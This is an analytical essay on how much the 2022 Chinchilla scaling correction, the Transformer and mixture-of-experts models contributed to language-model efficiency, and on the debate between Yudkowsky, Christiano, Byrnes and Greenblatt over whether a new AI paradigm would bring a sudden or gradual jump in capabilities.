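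*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) came close to reproducing a curve from the 2020 paper by matching its batch size and schedule and leaving the model's final layer out of the count. The schedule raised the learning rate from zero over a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs only 1.4 billion tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did. Researchers do not fully agree on how much each mistake contributed, but they agree that model size and data should grow about equally.

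The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the 2022 paper's graphs. The published equation from the third method did not fit these runs. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, and its margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding was one cause. The other, which the original researchers confirmed, was that the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. After the correction, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.51. The replication does not change the practical advice, but it changes the estimate of how much compute the old advice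 wasted.

### What the correction was worth

The gain from switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule grows with the training budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this gain by calculating how much compute a model built by the 2022 rule would need to match one built strictly by the 2020 rule. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, summarises the result as roughly no gain at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of about 10 or more at frontier scale. A revised version of the paper gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, its estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

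Their formula uses the faulty constants from 2022. The table compares its results with those from the same formula using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The last column converts both sets of results into months of progress at 15-fold annual growth.

| Budget (operations) | Gain, 2022 constants | Gain, corrected constants | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× | 1.1× | under 1 |
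| 10²² | 3.4× | 2.2× | 4 to 5 |
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 14× | 6.6× | 8 to 12 |
| 10²⁵ | 46× | 17× | 13 to 17 |

The gain from the 2022 correction grows with the training budget because the 2020 rule has the wrong exponent. With each tenfold increase in budget, the model the 2020 rule recommends becomes too large by another factor of 1.7.

But Gopher's developers did not follow the rule strictly. At their budget, it calls for a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, which is far more parameters relative to data than Gopher had. With Gopher's real size and data, the gain falls to about 4 using Gundlach and colleagues' constants and about 2 using the corrected ones, equivalent to three to six months of progress. GPT-3, which was smaller, wasted even less compute. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which recipe many models of the period followed, so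 their figures are for a hypothetical developer who followed the rule exactly.

Test scores suggest a somewhat larger step. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU in 2020, and Gopher scored 60.0 about a year and a half later. At that pace, Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain over Gopher would have taken about nine months. In contrast, 73 forecasters had expected the best score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 a year later, a pace at which the same gain would take about 14 months. Chinchilla passed their June 2023 figure in March 2022, but Gopher had already beaten their June 2022 figure, so the correction explains only part of the surprise. Two models are also a poor basis for a trend, and Chinchilla's other improvements account for some of its gain over Gopher.

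The jump was visible, but on any of these measures it was worth about a year of progress or less. It also happened in one developer's model, and other developers could use the new rule only in their next large training run, so the effect spread across the field more slowly.

Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute as Gopher to produce each token, because that compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For a company with many users, this saving could matter more than the twofold saving in training.

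### Why it could happen only once

Any training budget has one best division between model size and data, and a developer who has found it can gain nothing more by changing the division. A correction can recover at most the compute that the wrong division wasted. Moderate errors in model size also waste fairly little compute. On the corrected constants, a model twice the ideal size wastes about 16 per cent of its compute, and one four times too large wastes about half. For a correction to produce a tenfold gain, a developer's models would have to be about 15 times too large.

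The 2022 correction resembles a change in growth rate in one respect. Under the 2020 rule, each increase in hardware would have added less effective compute than it should have. A developer who followed that rule from Gopher's budget to 10²⁵ operations would have used five times as much hardware for only about a threefold increase in effective compute. The correction therefore raised both the developer's effective compute and the rate at which it grew with hardware. But that rate could rise only until effective compute grew in proportion to hardware, and then there was nothing further to correct.

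The 2022 correction can also look like continuing progress. Imagine an analyst who compares each new model with one built by the 2020 rule, using the corrected constants. At Gopher's budget the advantage is 6.6-fold. If budgets grow fivefold a year, they reach 10²⁵ operations less than two years later, and the advantage is then 17-fold. The analyst would record algorithmic progress of about 70 per cent a year, although nobody had changed the rule again. If the analyst instead compared each new model with one built by the 2022 rule, the rate would be zero. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the well-known estimate of an eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind, produced by the 2022 correction and one other one-time change, the Transformer.

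### Why it took two years, and whether it could happen again

Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed in their 2020 paper that two of their equations would eventually contradict each other, because compute-efficient training seemed to use too little data to reach the error they predicted for it. They estimated that this would happen at a training budget of around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's budget was two-thirds of that. The most obvious interpretation, they wrote, was that the equations would break down by then. They also speculated that the contradiction might mark the point where language models had extracted all the reliable information in text, which would have made it a limit of the technology rather than a flaw in the training recipe.

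Byrnes suggests two reasons for the delay: the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The first reason fits the figures well. At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues compared a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the size they took the 2020 rule to recommend, with one of 2.9 billion, the size given by their own rule. The smaller model performed better, but on the corrected constants the larger one wasted only about 10 per cent of its compute, so a developer at that scale had little reason to look for the error. The second reason is weaker, because each run at the largest of the nine fixed budgets used about half a per cent of Gopher's compute. A developer with the resources to train Gopher could therefore have run at least a partial check.

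Delay made the correction larger. In the table, the gain more than doubles between Gopher's budget and 10²⁵ operations. Had every developer followed the 2020 rule until budgets reached 10²⁶, the correction would have been worth a factor of about 40 on the corrected constants, or 16 months of progress. Forethought points out that, in general, an improvement of this kind is worth more the later it is found, but that larger budgets also make it easier to notice. In the 2020 case the second effect seems to have mattered more, since the correction came when the real loss was still only a factor of two to four.

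Developers now seem unlikely to make a similar error in dividing a training budget between model size and data. Several groups have repeated the measurements, and a developer can compare two model sizes using a small fraction of its full budget. Errors are more likely outside the range of the 2022 experiments, in which models were trained on almost all of their text only once. Under the 2022 rule, a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 21 trillion tokens, and a developer without enough good text has to repeat some of it. Hoffmann and colleagues also found signs that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than their rule implies.

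Less is known about the later stages of training. Many developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought found no published work that shows how the gain from this varies with compute. A developer could therefore be dividing its budget badly between this stage and pre-training, with no public formula to check against. The resulting waste might exceed Gopher's, but developers could correct the mistake only once. The waste would also have to be far greater than Gopher's to matter as much as people who expect a sudden jump suppose, since even a hundredfold waste equals only 20 months of progress.

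### How developers choose model size now

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but most companies also want to limit the cost of running the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that developers deliberately trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run.

Training a smaller model on more data can reduce total compute. According to the corrected equation, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would match Chinchilla's error if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute, but each token it read or wrote for users would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. A company that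 expects much more use than that would save more compute with an even smaller model.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter. A model's ratio therefore no longer shows whether its developer made a mistake. If the developer used part of the training compute to make the model cheaper to run, an analyst who judges the model by its training compute alone will underestimate the developer's methods.

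## Gains that grow as computing power grows

The 2022 correction helped small training runs very little but helped large ones a good deal. The Transformer follows the same pattern, with much bigger numbers. The full effect of such a method depends on computers that do not yet exist when it is invented.

A gain is scale-independent if it is the same factor at every training budget. A method that halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁵ operations then also halves it for a run of 10²⁵, so one test at any size is enough to measure the gain. A scale-dependent gain grows or shrinks as the budget increases, so researchers have to test the method at several sizes and fit a curve. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the removal of poor text before training, in which filtering helped small runs but its benefit shrank as compute grew. With enough compute, it was best to leave the text unfiltered.

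### Two curves with different slopes

Prediction error has a floor, and the part above it falls roughly as a power of training compute C:

old method: error above the floor = a ÷ C^p

new method: error above the floor = b ÷ C^q

On a graph with logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and p and q set how steeply they fall. To match a run of size C with the new method, the old method needs some larger amount of compute, C′, for which a ÷ C′^p = b ÷ C^q. Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

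gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every budget. If q is larger, the lines move apart and the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted slopes of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these numbers the exponent in the last formula is 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Suppose someone finds a method with this advantage in slope when the largest runs use 10²⁰ operations, and suppose it only doubles efficiency at that size. If compute then grows fivefold a year, the gain develops like this:

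| Years after the discovery | Compute in the largest runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 2× |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7× |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²² | 24× |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 85× |

When the method is discovered, it provides a gain equal to about three months of progress at g = 15. Six years later, even though nobody has improved the method, it provides the same gain as using 85 times as much hardware.

### The LSTM and the Transformer compared

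An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained both designs on the same kind of web text, using Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design, fitted a line to the best runs, and calculated how much compute each design needed to reach a given error.

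The first version of their paper appeared in 2025, and most discussion uses its figures. A revised version changes them somewhat.

| Comparison | First version | Revised version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, easier error target | 6.3× | 7.9× | Measured |
| Transformer over LSTM, harder error target | 26× | 29× | Measured |
| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 budgets | 91× | 77× | Extrapolated |
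| All advances together, 2023 budgets | 6,930× | 3,360× | Extrapolated, partly from other studies |

Forethought, using the first version, places the two measured comparisons at roughly 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations and puts the gain in the second at 28×. A single figure for the Transformer's gain, such as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 7.2, is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it holds.

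The 2023 budget in the table is about 60,000 times the compute used to train the largest Transformer in the experiment, which was about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the formula C = 6 × N × D. Small errors in the slopes matter a lot in an extrapolation this long. If the LSTM's slope were 0.075 instead of 0.067, five tenfold increases in compute would raise the gain 16-fold instead of 87-fold.

The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the Transformer's. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite plain gradient descent, an older optimiser that researchers long thought unsuited to Transformers. In 2025, a study found settings that brought it close to the modern standard. Earlier studies disagree on whether a network's design affects the slope.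 Several found little difference, but one on speech also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. Josephson's group, whose experiment on smaller refinements appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, put the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

### Small refinements that overlap

Gundlach's group also used ablation experiments to measure what individual refinements contribute. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and recorded how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

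| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Activation function (the formula that determines each unit's output) | 1.17× |
| Representation of word order | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | 1.67× |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once to imitate an early Transformer. Based on the product of the separate results, efficiency should have fallen by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so testing parts one by one exaggerates what each new part added. However,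 the 1.33 figure comes from fitted lines, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

The early and modern Transformers also had nearly the same slope. At least in models this small, the refinements made after 2017 seem to provide modest gains that don't depend on scale.

### How much of the total came from hardware

The revised total gain of 3,360 at 2023 budgets multiplies three factors: 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by the 2020 rule, 3.7 from the 2022 correction to that rule, and about 2.6 from everything else. The first two make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The experiments directly support only part of this calculation, because the 3.7 comes from a formula and much of the 2.6 comes from other studies. Under different assumptions the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, but the Transformer and the 2022 correction still account for the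 larger share.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might fill most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to a factor of 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenization, but leave both out as too uncertain.

The first version shows most clearly how much of the gain depended on hardware. It continued the calculation to 2025 and gave a total gain of about 21,400-fold. According to Forethought, the same advances would have produced only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. On a logarithmic scale, 155 is half of 21,400, so larger compute budgets accounted for the other half of the gain. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, without which algorithms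 at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations would barely have improved in eight years.

### How one idea comes to look like steady progress

The 2022 correction could look like continuing progress when measured against the old rule, and the Transformer has the same effect on a larger scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes supposes that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold between the budgets of 2018 and those of 2025. A field that switched to Transformers in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes would then seem to improve its algorithms by about 39 per cent a year. The first version of the MIT paper includes a similar calculation, using its own slopes, in which a series of identical modern Transformers is trained on ever larger budgets. The series improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against other Transformers.

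Algorithmic progress can therefore look smooth even when innovations are lumpy. An idea arrives all at once, but much of its benefit comes as computing power grows, which happens steadily because companies buy more hardware every year. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that the steady pace of algorithmic progress may be due more to steadily growing budgets than to a steady supply of discoveries.

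Growth in computing power only partly smoothed the Transformer's gain. If the extrapolated gain of 77 at 2017 budgets is right, well over half of the logarithmic gain that the design had reached by 2023 was available from the start. At g = 15, a factor of 77 equals 19 months of progress. The rest of the gain came as budgets grew, so it was not part of the same jump. At 2023 budgets, the Transformer and the 2022 correction are together worth a factor of about 1,300, but that figure partly reflects six years of hardware purchases and should not be credited entirely to the 2017 insight. Whether a new method causes a jump depends on its gain at the budgets of the time, which may be far smaller than its gain at later, larger budgets.

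Byrnes had doubts about how neatly the first version explained the earlier estimate, because it leaves out, among other things, the methods that let models handle long texts, which he thought should account for part of that estimate. The revision's lower total leaves room for these methods.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest of the supposedly constant gains, which comes from mixture-of-experts models, may also depend on scale. In these models, many of the layers contain separate small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token, while an ordinary, or dense, model uses them all. The MIT paper treats this advantage as a constant factor of 2.

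In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran over 100 experiments on models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Their fitted curves imply that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ operations.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and also found that the gain grows as a power of compute. For a design that activates about 3 per cent of its experts per token, they predicted a gain of just over 7 times at 10²² operations. They then trained such a model, with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active at a time), and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, but the first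 used less than a seventh of the compute. This comparison directly tests the size of the gain near 10²² operations, while the finding that the gain grows with compute is inferred from the smaller runs.

The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, which may be partly due to how much text each kind of model gets. A commenter in *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, an online discussion of the MIT paper, cites a study in which activating one expert in 8 gave a threefold gain and activating one in 32 gave a sixfold gain. But the sparser models also needed three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, to perform best, so a comparison that gives both kinds of model the same ratio of tokens to parameters will understate the gain.

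It is also less certain that the gain grows than that it exceeds 2. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and not the exponent, in which case the lines stay parallel. Even by Krajewski and colleagues' figures, the gain only doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold. Over the same range, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would rise about 87-fold.

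Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable problems also works better at scale, because training has nothing to reinforce when a model almost never succeeds, and small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. It considers this evidence only suggestive.

### An important idea found late

When the gains from an advance grow with compute, they are spread over time only if someone finds the advance early. Delay made the 2022 correction larger, and it could increase the gain from a method with a better slope by much more. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would be worth a factor of 3 today but a factor of 100 if its discovery were delayed. If the algorithm had the Transformer's advantage in slope, compute would have to grow about 8,400-fold for its value to rise that much, which would take five and a half years at a fivefold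 annual pace. The algorithm would add five months of progress on the first day if it were found now, and 20 months if it were found then.

The Transformer would have caused a larger jump if nobody had thought of it until 2023. Developers could then have replaced a well-tuned LSTM with a design about 1,300 times as efficient, which equals 32 months of progress at g = 15. Without the Transformer, g would also have been lower. If hardware grew fivefold a year and the remaining refinements added 30 per cent, g would be 6.5 and the jump would be nearly four years. This is well short of AI Impacts' ten years but several times larger than any jump the 2022 correction produced.

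Participants in the online discussion drew opposite conclusions from the same history. One argued that if two changes produced 91 per cent of the progress up to 2025, nobody can predict what a third would do. Another agreed that two cases are a small sample, but said all the other software improvements had been minor, which suggested that software without more hardware would be a "damp squib". Two cases are too few to estimate how often such changes occur, so a third remains possible.

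As with the 2022 correction, the reply to this worry is that an idea whose gains grow with scale becomes harder to miss as computing power grows. Forethought gives the example of a researcher who stumbles on the Transformer in 2026 and implements it terribly. The researcher might get a hundredfold improvement over LSTMs instead of a thousandfold one, but would still notice it. More people can also look for such ideas, because experiments that once needed a leading company's budget become affordable to others.

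According to the formula, an idea with the Transformer's advantage in slope would show a gain about 15 times smaller in an experiment a thousand times smaller than a frontier run. An idea worth a factor of 100 at the frontier would still show a factor of about 7 in the small experiment, and anyone who tried it would take it seriously. An idea worth a factor of 10 at the frontier would show a factor of 0.7 and would look worse than the existing method. So this reply is strongest for the largest hidden gains, which are the ones that could cause a large jump, while medium-sized gains can more easily stay hidden.

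Researchers can also measure how fast a gain grows with computing power, not just how large it is. Tom Davidson has objected to claims about advances that stay hidden until large scale, because researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. The MIT results support him, since the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer showed up in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Josephson replies in Epoch AI's newsletter that leading companies now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, so the experiments are small only compared with a frontier run. That is true, but it also means that these companies routinely test ideas at sizes where a large scale-dependent gain would be visible.

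An innovation whose gains grow with computing power need not cause a sudden jump in capabilities, because researchers may discover it before it becomes valuable. Multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory, is one example. Researchers introduced it in 2019, when models were so small that memory hardly mattered, so its benefits were not obvious at first. As models grew, memory became a problem and developers adopted the method.

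A flawed experiment can mislead researchers about how a gain changes with model size, even when the idea is well known and has been tested at several sizes. This happened with mixture-of-experts models. Researchers had used them in language models since 2017, but an influential 2022 study concluded that dense models would overtake them as size increased. The study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger ones, and kept the experts at a fixed size. Two years later, Krajewski and colleagues varied both and found the opposite trend. The delay was short, though, and companies kept building mixture-of-experts models in the meantime.

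More compute makes a trial of the Transformer more convincing, but someone still has to think of the Transformer first. The reply is therefore much stronger for variations on current methods, which thousands of researchers try every year, than for a different kind of AI that few people are working on, which is what Byrnes expects. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he reads the record of language models as modest support for the view that, within a paradigm, a field quickly gets close to the best efficiency its data and hardware allow. He takes this as a reason to expect a sudden takeoff after a change of paradigm, since the new approach would soon approach its own limit. He also expects it to need little training data and very little compute, so its developers could test and improve it quickly. If he is right about the compute, though, a great many people already have the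 hardware to find this approach, and only the difficulty of the idea could explain why nobody has found it yet.

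## Whether the first working version of a new idea is weak

A large insight causes a sudden jump only if its first working version already delivers most of the gain. People who expect gradual progress doubt that this will happen, because the first version of almost any technology is poor. Their argument has three steps:

1. The first version of a new method works badly. Its inventors have not yet found good settings, the supporting tricks or an efficient way to run it.
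2. People adopt it once it slightly beats the existing method, or once it improves the existing method as an added part.
3. Bringing it from there to full strength takes a lot more work.

Suppose that systems built with the existing method improve 15-fold a year in effective compute. A new method starts out 100 times worse but improves 60-fold a year, so it gains a factor of four on the old one each year and catches up after 3.3 years. At that point the best system is still where the trend predicted. Progress is faster from then on, but there is no sudden jump. If the new method's developers work in secret for another year after it catches up, outsiders then see a sudden fourfold gain, equal to about six months of progress at the old rate.

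A new method that starts weak can still improve quickly. If it improved a millionfold a year, the best system would follow the existing trend until the new method caught up with the old one, and would then improve about five times as fast as before. Most of the disagreement is about how long it takes to improve a method after its first working version.

Christiano makes the most general version of the argument, which is that a new idea usually starts out worse than what people already have. In a small field, nobody may notice the idea until it takes the lead, but where a lot of money is at stake, people start investing in it well before then. He thinks digital computers and early cars followed this pattern. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano also considered an AI that could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day. Christiano answered that years earlier someone would have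 had a system that could do the same in a month, and that system would have reached overwhelming power first.

He made a similar forecast for Codex, OpenAI's then-new programming assistant. He considered the first version almost useless and guessed that it would soon earn under $10 million a year, with revenue then doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, so his view is hard to test on ordinary products.

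### A weak successor to language models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applies the argument to a paradigm that might replace language models. He argues that someone will build a worse AI with the new approach before anyone builds a full AGI with it. Developers would probably also use a language model as one component of the new system, so the first benefits would appear as improvements to existing products.

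In his reply to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Greenblatt adds that "worse" can mean more expensive. Byrnes expects that people will eventually train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on so little hardware, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. That system would be capable but very inefficient, and the world would already be changing by the time one graphics card was enough to train a superintelligence.

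Greenblatt's historical example is the shift from MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play games, to language models. The two are very different, yet he sees no large break in benchmark scores when the field's attention moved from one to the other. This is a fairly weak test because, as he says himself, MuZero's approach was not much use for the tasks people cared about, so language models never had to overtake it on those tasks.

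### One missing ingredient

Yudkowsky objects that most of a technology need not have most of its effect. As an example, he imagines an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later AI, and denies that it must have 95 per cent of the later AI's intelligence. It would have 95 per cent if each insight added a separate twentieth of the total. But if an AI needs all 20 insights to work at all, the earlier one has no capability, and the last insight produces the whole effect at once.

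He gives several examples of the second kind. An hour before the builders of the first nuclear reactor had a critical pile, they had one that was almost critical. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower than their successful one. Some neural networks barely learn until someone adds batch normalisation, a technique that keeps their internal numbers in a stable range. Christiano accepts that this happens all the time in individual AI projects, but he doesn't think it happens at the frontier, where the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. For computing problems that people care about, his rough guess is that big jumps account for a tenth of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

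Yudkowsky doubts that the leading teams will be looking in the right place. He thinks important technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, where there is too little investment for several groups to try the same thing. Many companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he knew of no other team of about 15 people, with access to a large company's chips, trying to build a similar system. Similarly, someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Total spending on AI is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly people have explored any particular idea.

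Spending can also smooth out progress past a threshold that everyone knows about. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach that speed early. The first such gun would be a large jump in speed but a small one in value for money. This smoothing happens only if people know in advance where the threshold is and how to approach it, which Yudkowsky doubts in the case of AGI.

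AI Impacts also considers an argument it calls "starting high". The width of aeroplanes started at 40 feet rather than growing from near zero, and the first AGI might likewise start high on some measure that matters. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability were important, people would already have been pursuing the same ends by other means. For example, an AI that could revolutionise the economy would also raise the profit its owners could make from given resources, and a broad measure like that has a long past trend. An important high start would therefore also be a jump in a measure with a past trend, and AI Impacts finds such jumps rare, though this doesn't show that the broad measure would rise smoothly.

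### A simple core of intelligence

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, researchers might find it in a single step. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. The reasons people give for it include that evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go might suffice for a large class of other intellectual work. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. It would take the argument more seriously if intelligence proved unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its research has found.

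Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a core exists. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The design has to fit in the rather small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so a very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

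Byrnes argues that such a core could exist without anyone having found it, because a simple idea can be hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproven despite a $1 million prize that has stood for years, but its eventual proof might still be short. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided an elegant framework.

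Greenblatt answers that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but discovering what to put in it took many years of research. Greenblatt seems right about this, since we can infer little from the length of a finished method about how many failed versions came before it or how well they worked. He also thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, while Byrnes thinks people tend to overstate the brain's complexity.

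### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

Byrnes agrees that early versions will be weak, but he claims they will be too weak for anyone to care about. He also claims that almost no research separates the first version people do care about from superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He guesses that superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research from the point when the new method first does something impressive that points towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge commercial opportunity. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

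Byrnes expects the gap between the two thresholds to last zero to two years in calendar time. At the low end, a single training run of perhaps a couple of weeks would pass both, and the developers would still be exploring what they had built when it became superintelligent. He expects this short gap even if AI systems contribute nothing to the research, and self-improvement would shorten it further.

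Language models make the early stage of a new method harder to see. The method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do things that language models cannot, and they can already do a great deal. Byrnes thinks that shortly before its breakthrough, it would probably be like probabilistic programming today, a niche field with a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters. In the example where the new method catches up with the existing one, the better the existing method is, the longer the new one improves without affecting the best system. Success with language models could therefore make a later paradigm change look more sudden.

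#### Learning by imitation

Byrnes expects such a small gap mainly because the new method will not learn by imitation. Language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but helps less as they approach the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities without that help. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. He can't think of any obstacle that would stop a brain-like system just short of superintelligence without having stopped it much earlier.

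Greenblatt thinks developers would also train the new algorithm to imitate humans. The brain may make little use of imitation, but an engineer could modify a brain-like algorithm and train it on a vast amount of the best human data, perhaps using 10²⁶ operations. This would produce a useful product earlier, while the underlying method was still poor, and so spread progress over a longer period.

Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. If Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation, she would probably understand less than she does now, when she can stop and ask what he means. She benefits from predicting what Bob would say, but not from copying him. Byrnes expects a system that relies partly on copying to be no better than a language model, in which case it would fall outside the period he is discussing.

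Greenblatt replies that language models do more than copy. Training on miscellaneous computer code improves them in many other contexts, and people learn in a similar way, though from much less data. He needs to show only that developers can make some use of human data, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it unaided. This is easier to defend because engineers can try any combination. But progress would be smoother only if one combination slightly outperformed the best language models, and nobody can test that without a working brain-like method.

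#### What would slow it down

Christiano's argument suggests that developers would use every easy source of improvement early to make up for whatever the new method still lacked. They would make the system larger, run it faster and copy it before it reached human level. Byrnes accepts this for any one source of improvement but not for all of them together. He thinks gradual progress would require some remaining obstacle that lets the method do impressive things yet keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot see what that obstacle would be.

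Greenblatt suggests that the first version to match top human experts might be inefficient, needing perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a person's brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would take more than six years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or three years if it improved tenfold a year. Closing it within Byrnes's maximum of two years would require efficiency to rise about 32-fold a year.

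Byrnes thinks language models' rates of improvement are the wrong guide to how a brain-like method would improve. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that their long series of efficiency gains, to the extent that it is real, arose because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and a brain-like method would not need them. He also expects neuroscience to help, because once researchers understand in outline how the brain works things out, they can consult some 100,000 papers on its details whenever they get stuck. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI systems can automate AI research. Nobody has yet used those papers to build an algorithm that rivals the cortex, so it is hard to know how many of the details matter.

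### What evolution's small steps imply

Yudkowsky relies on the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's explanation for this gap is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful. AI Impacts similarly suggests that someone aiming for human-like success could make an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. It adds that human success may owe more to language and the sharing of inventions than to individual intelligence.

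Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear reactors either. It selected their ancestors for skills like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the result could also do physics. He thinks this shows that a small change to a design can greatly widen what it can do, whatever the designer was aiming for. The example shows that such changes exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers would find one before they had built something useful in another way.

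A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues from evolution that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should partly work. Natural selection works in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps, so the commenter reasons that the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. The commenter admits that one innovation might still provide most of the value.

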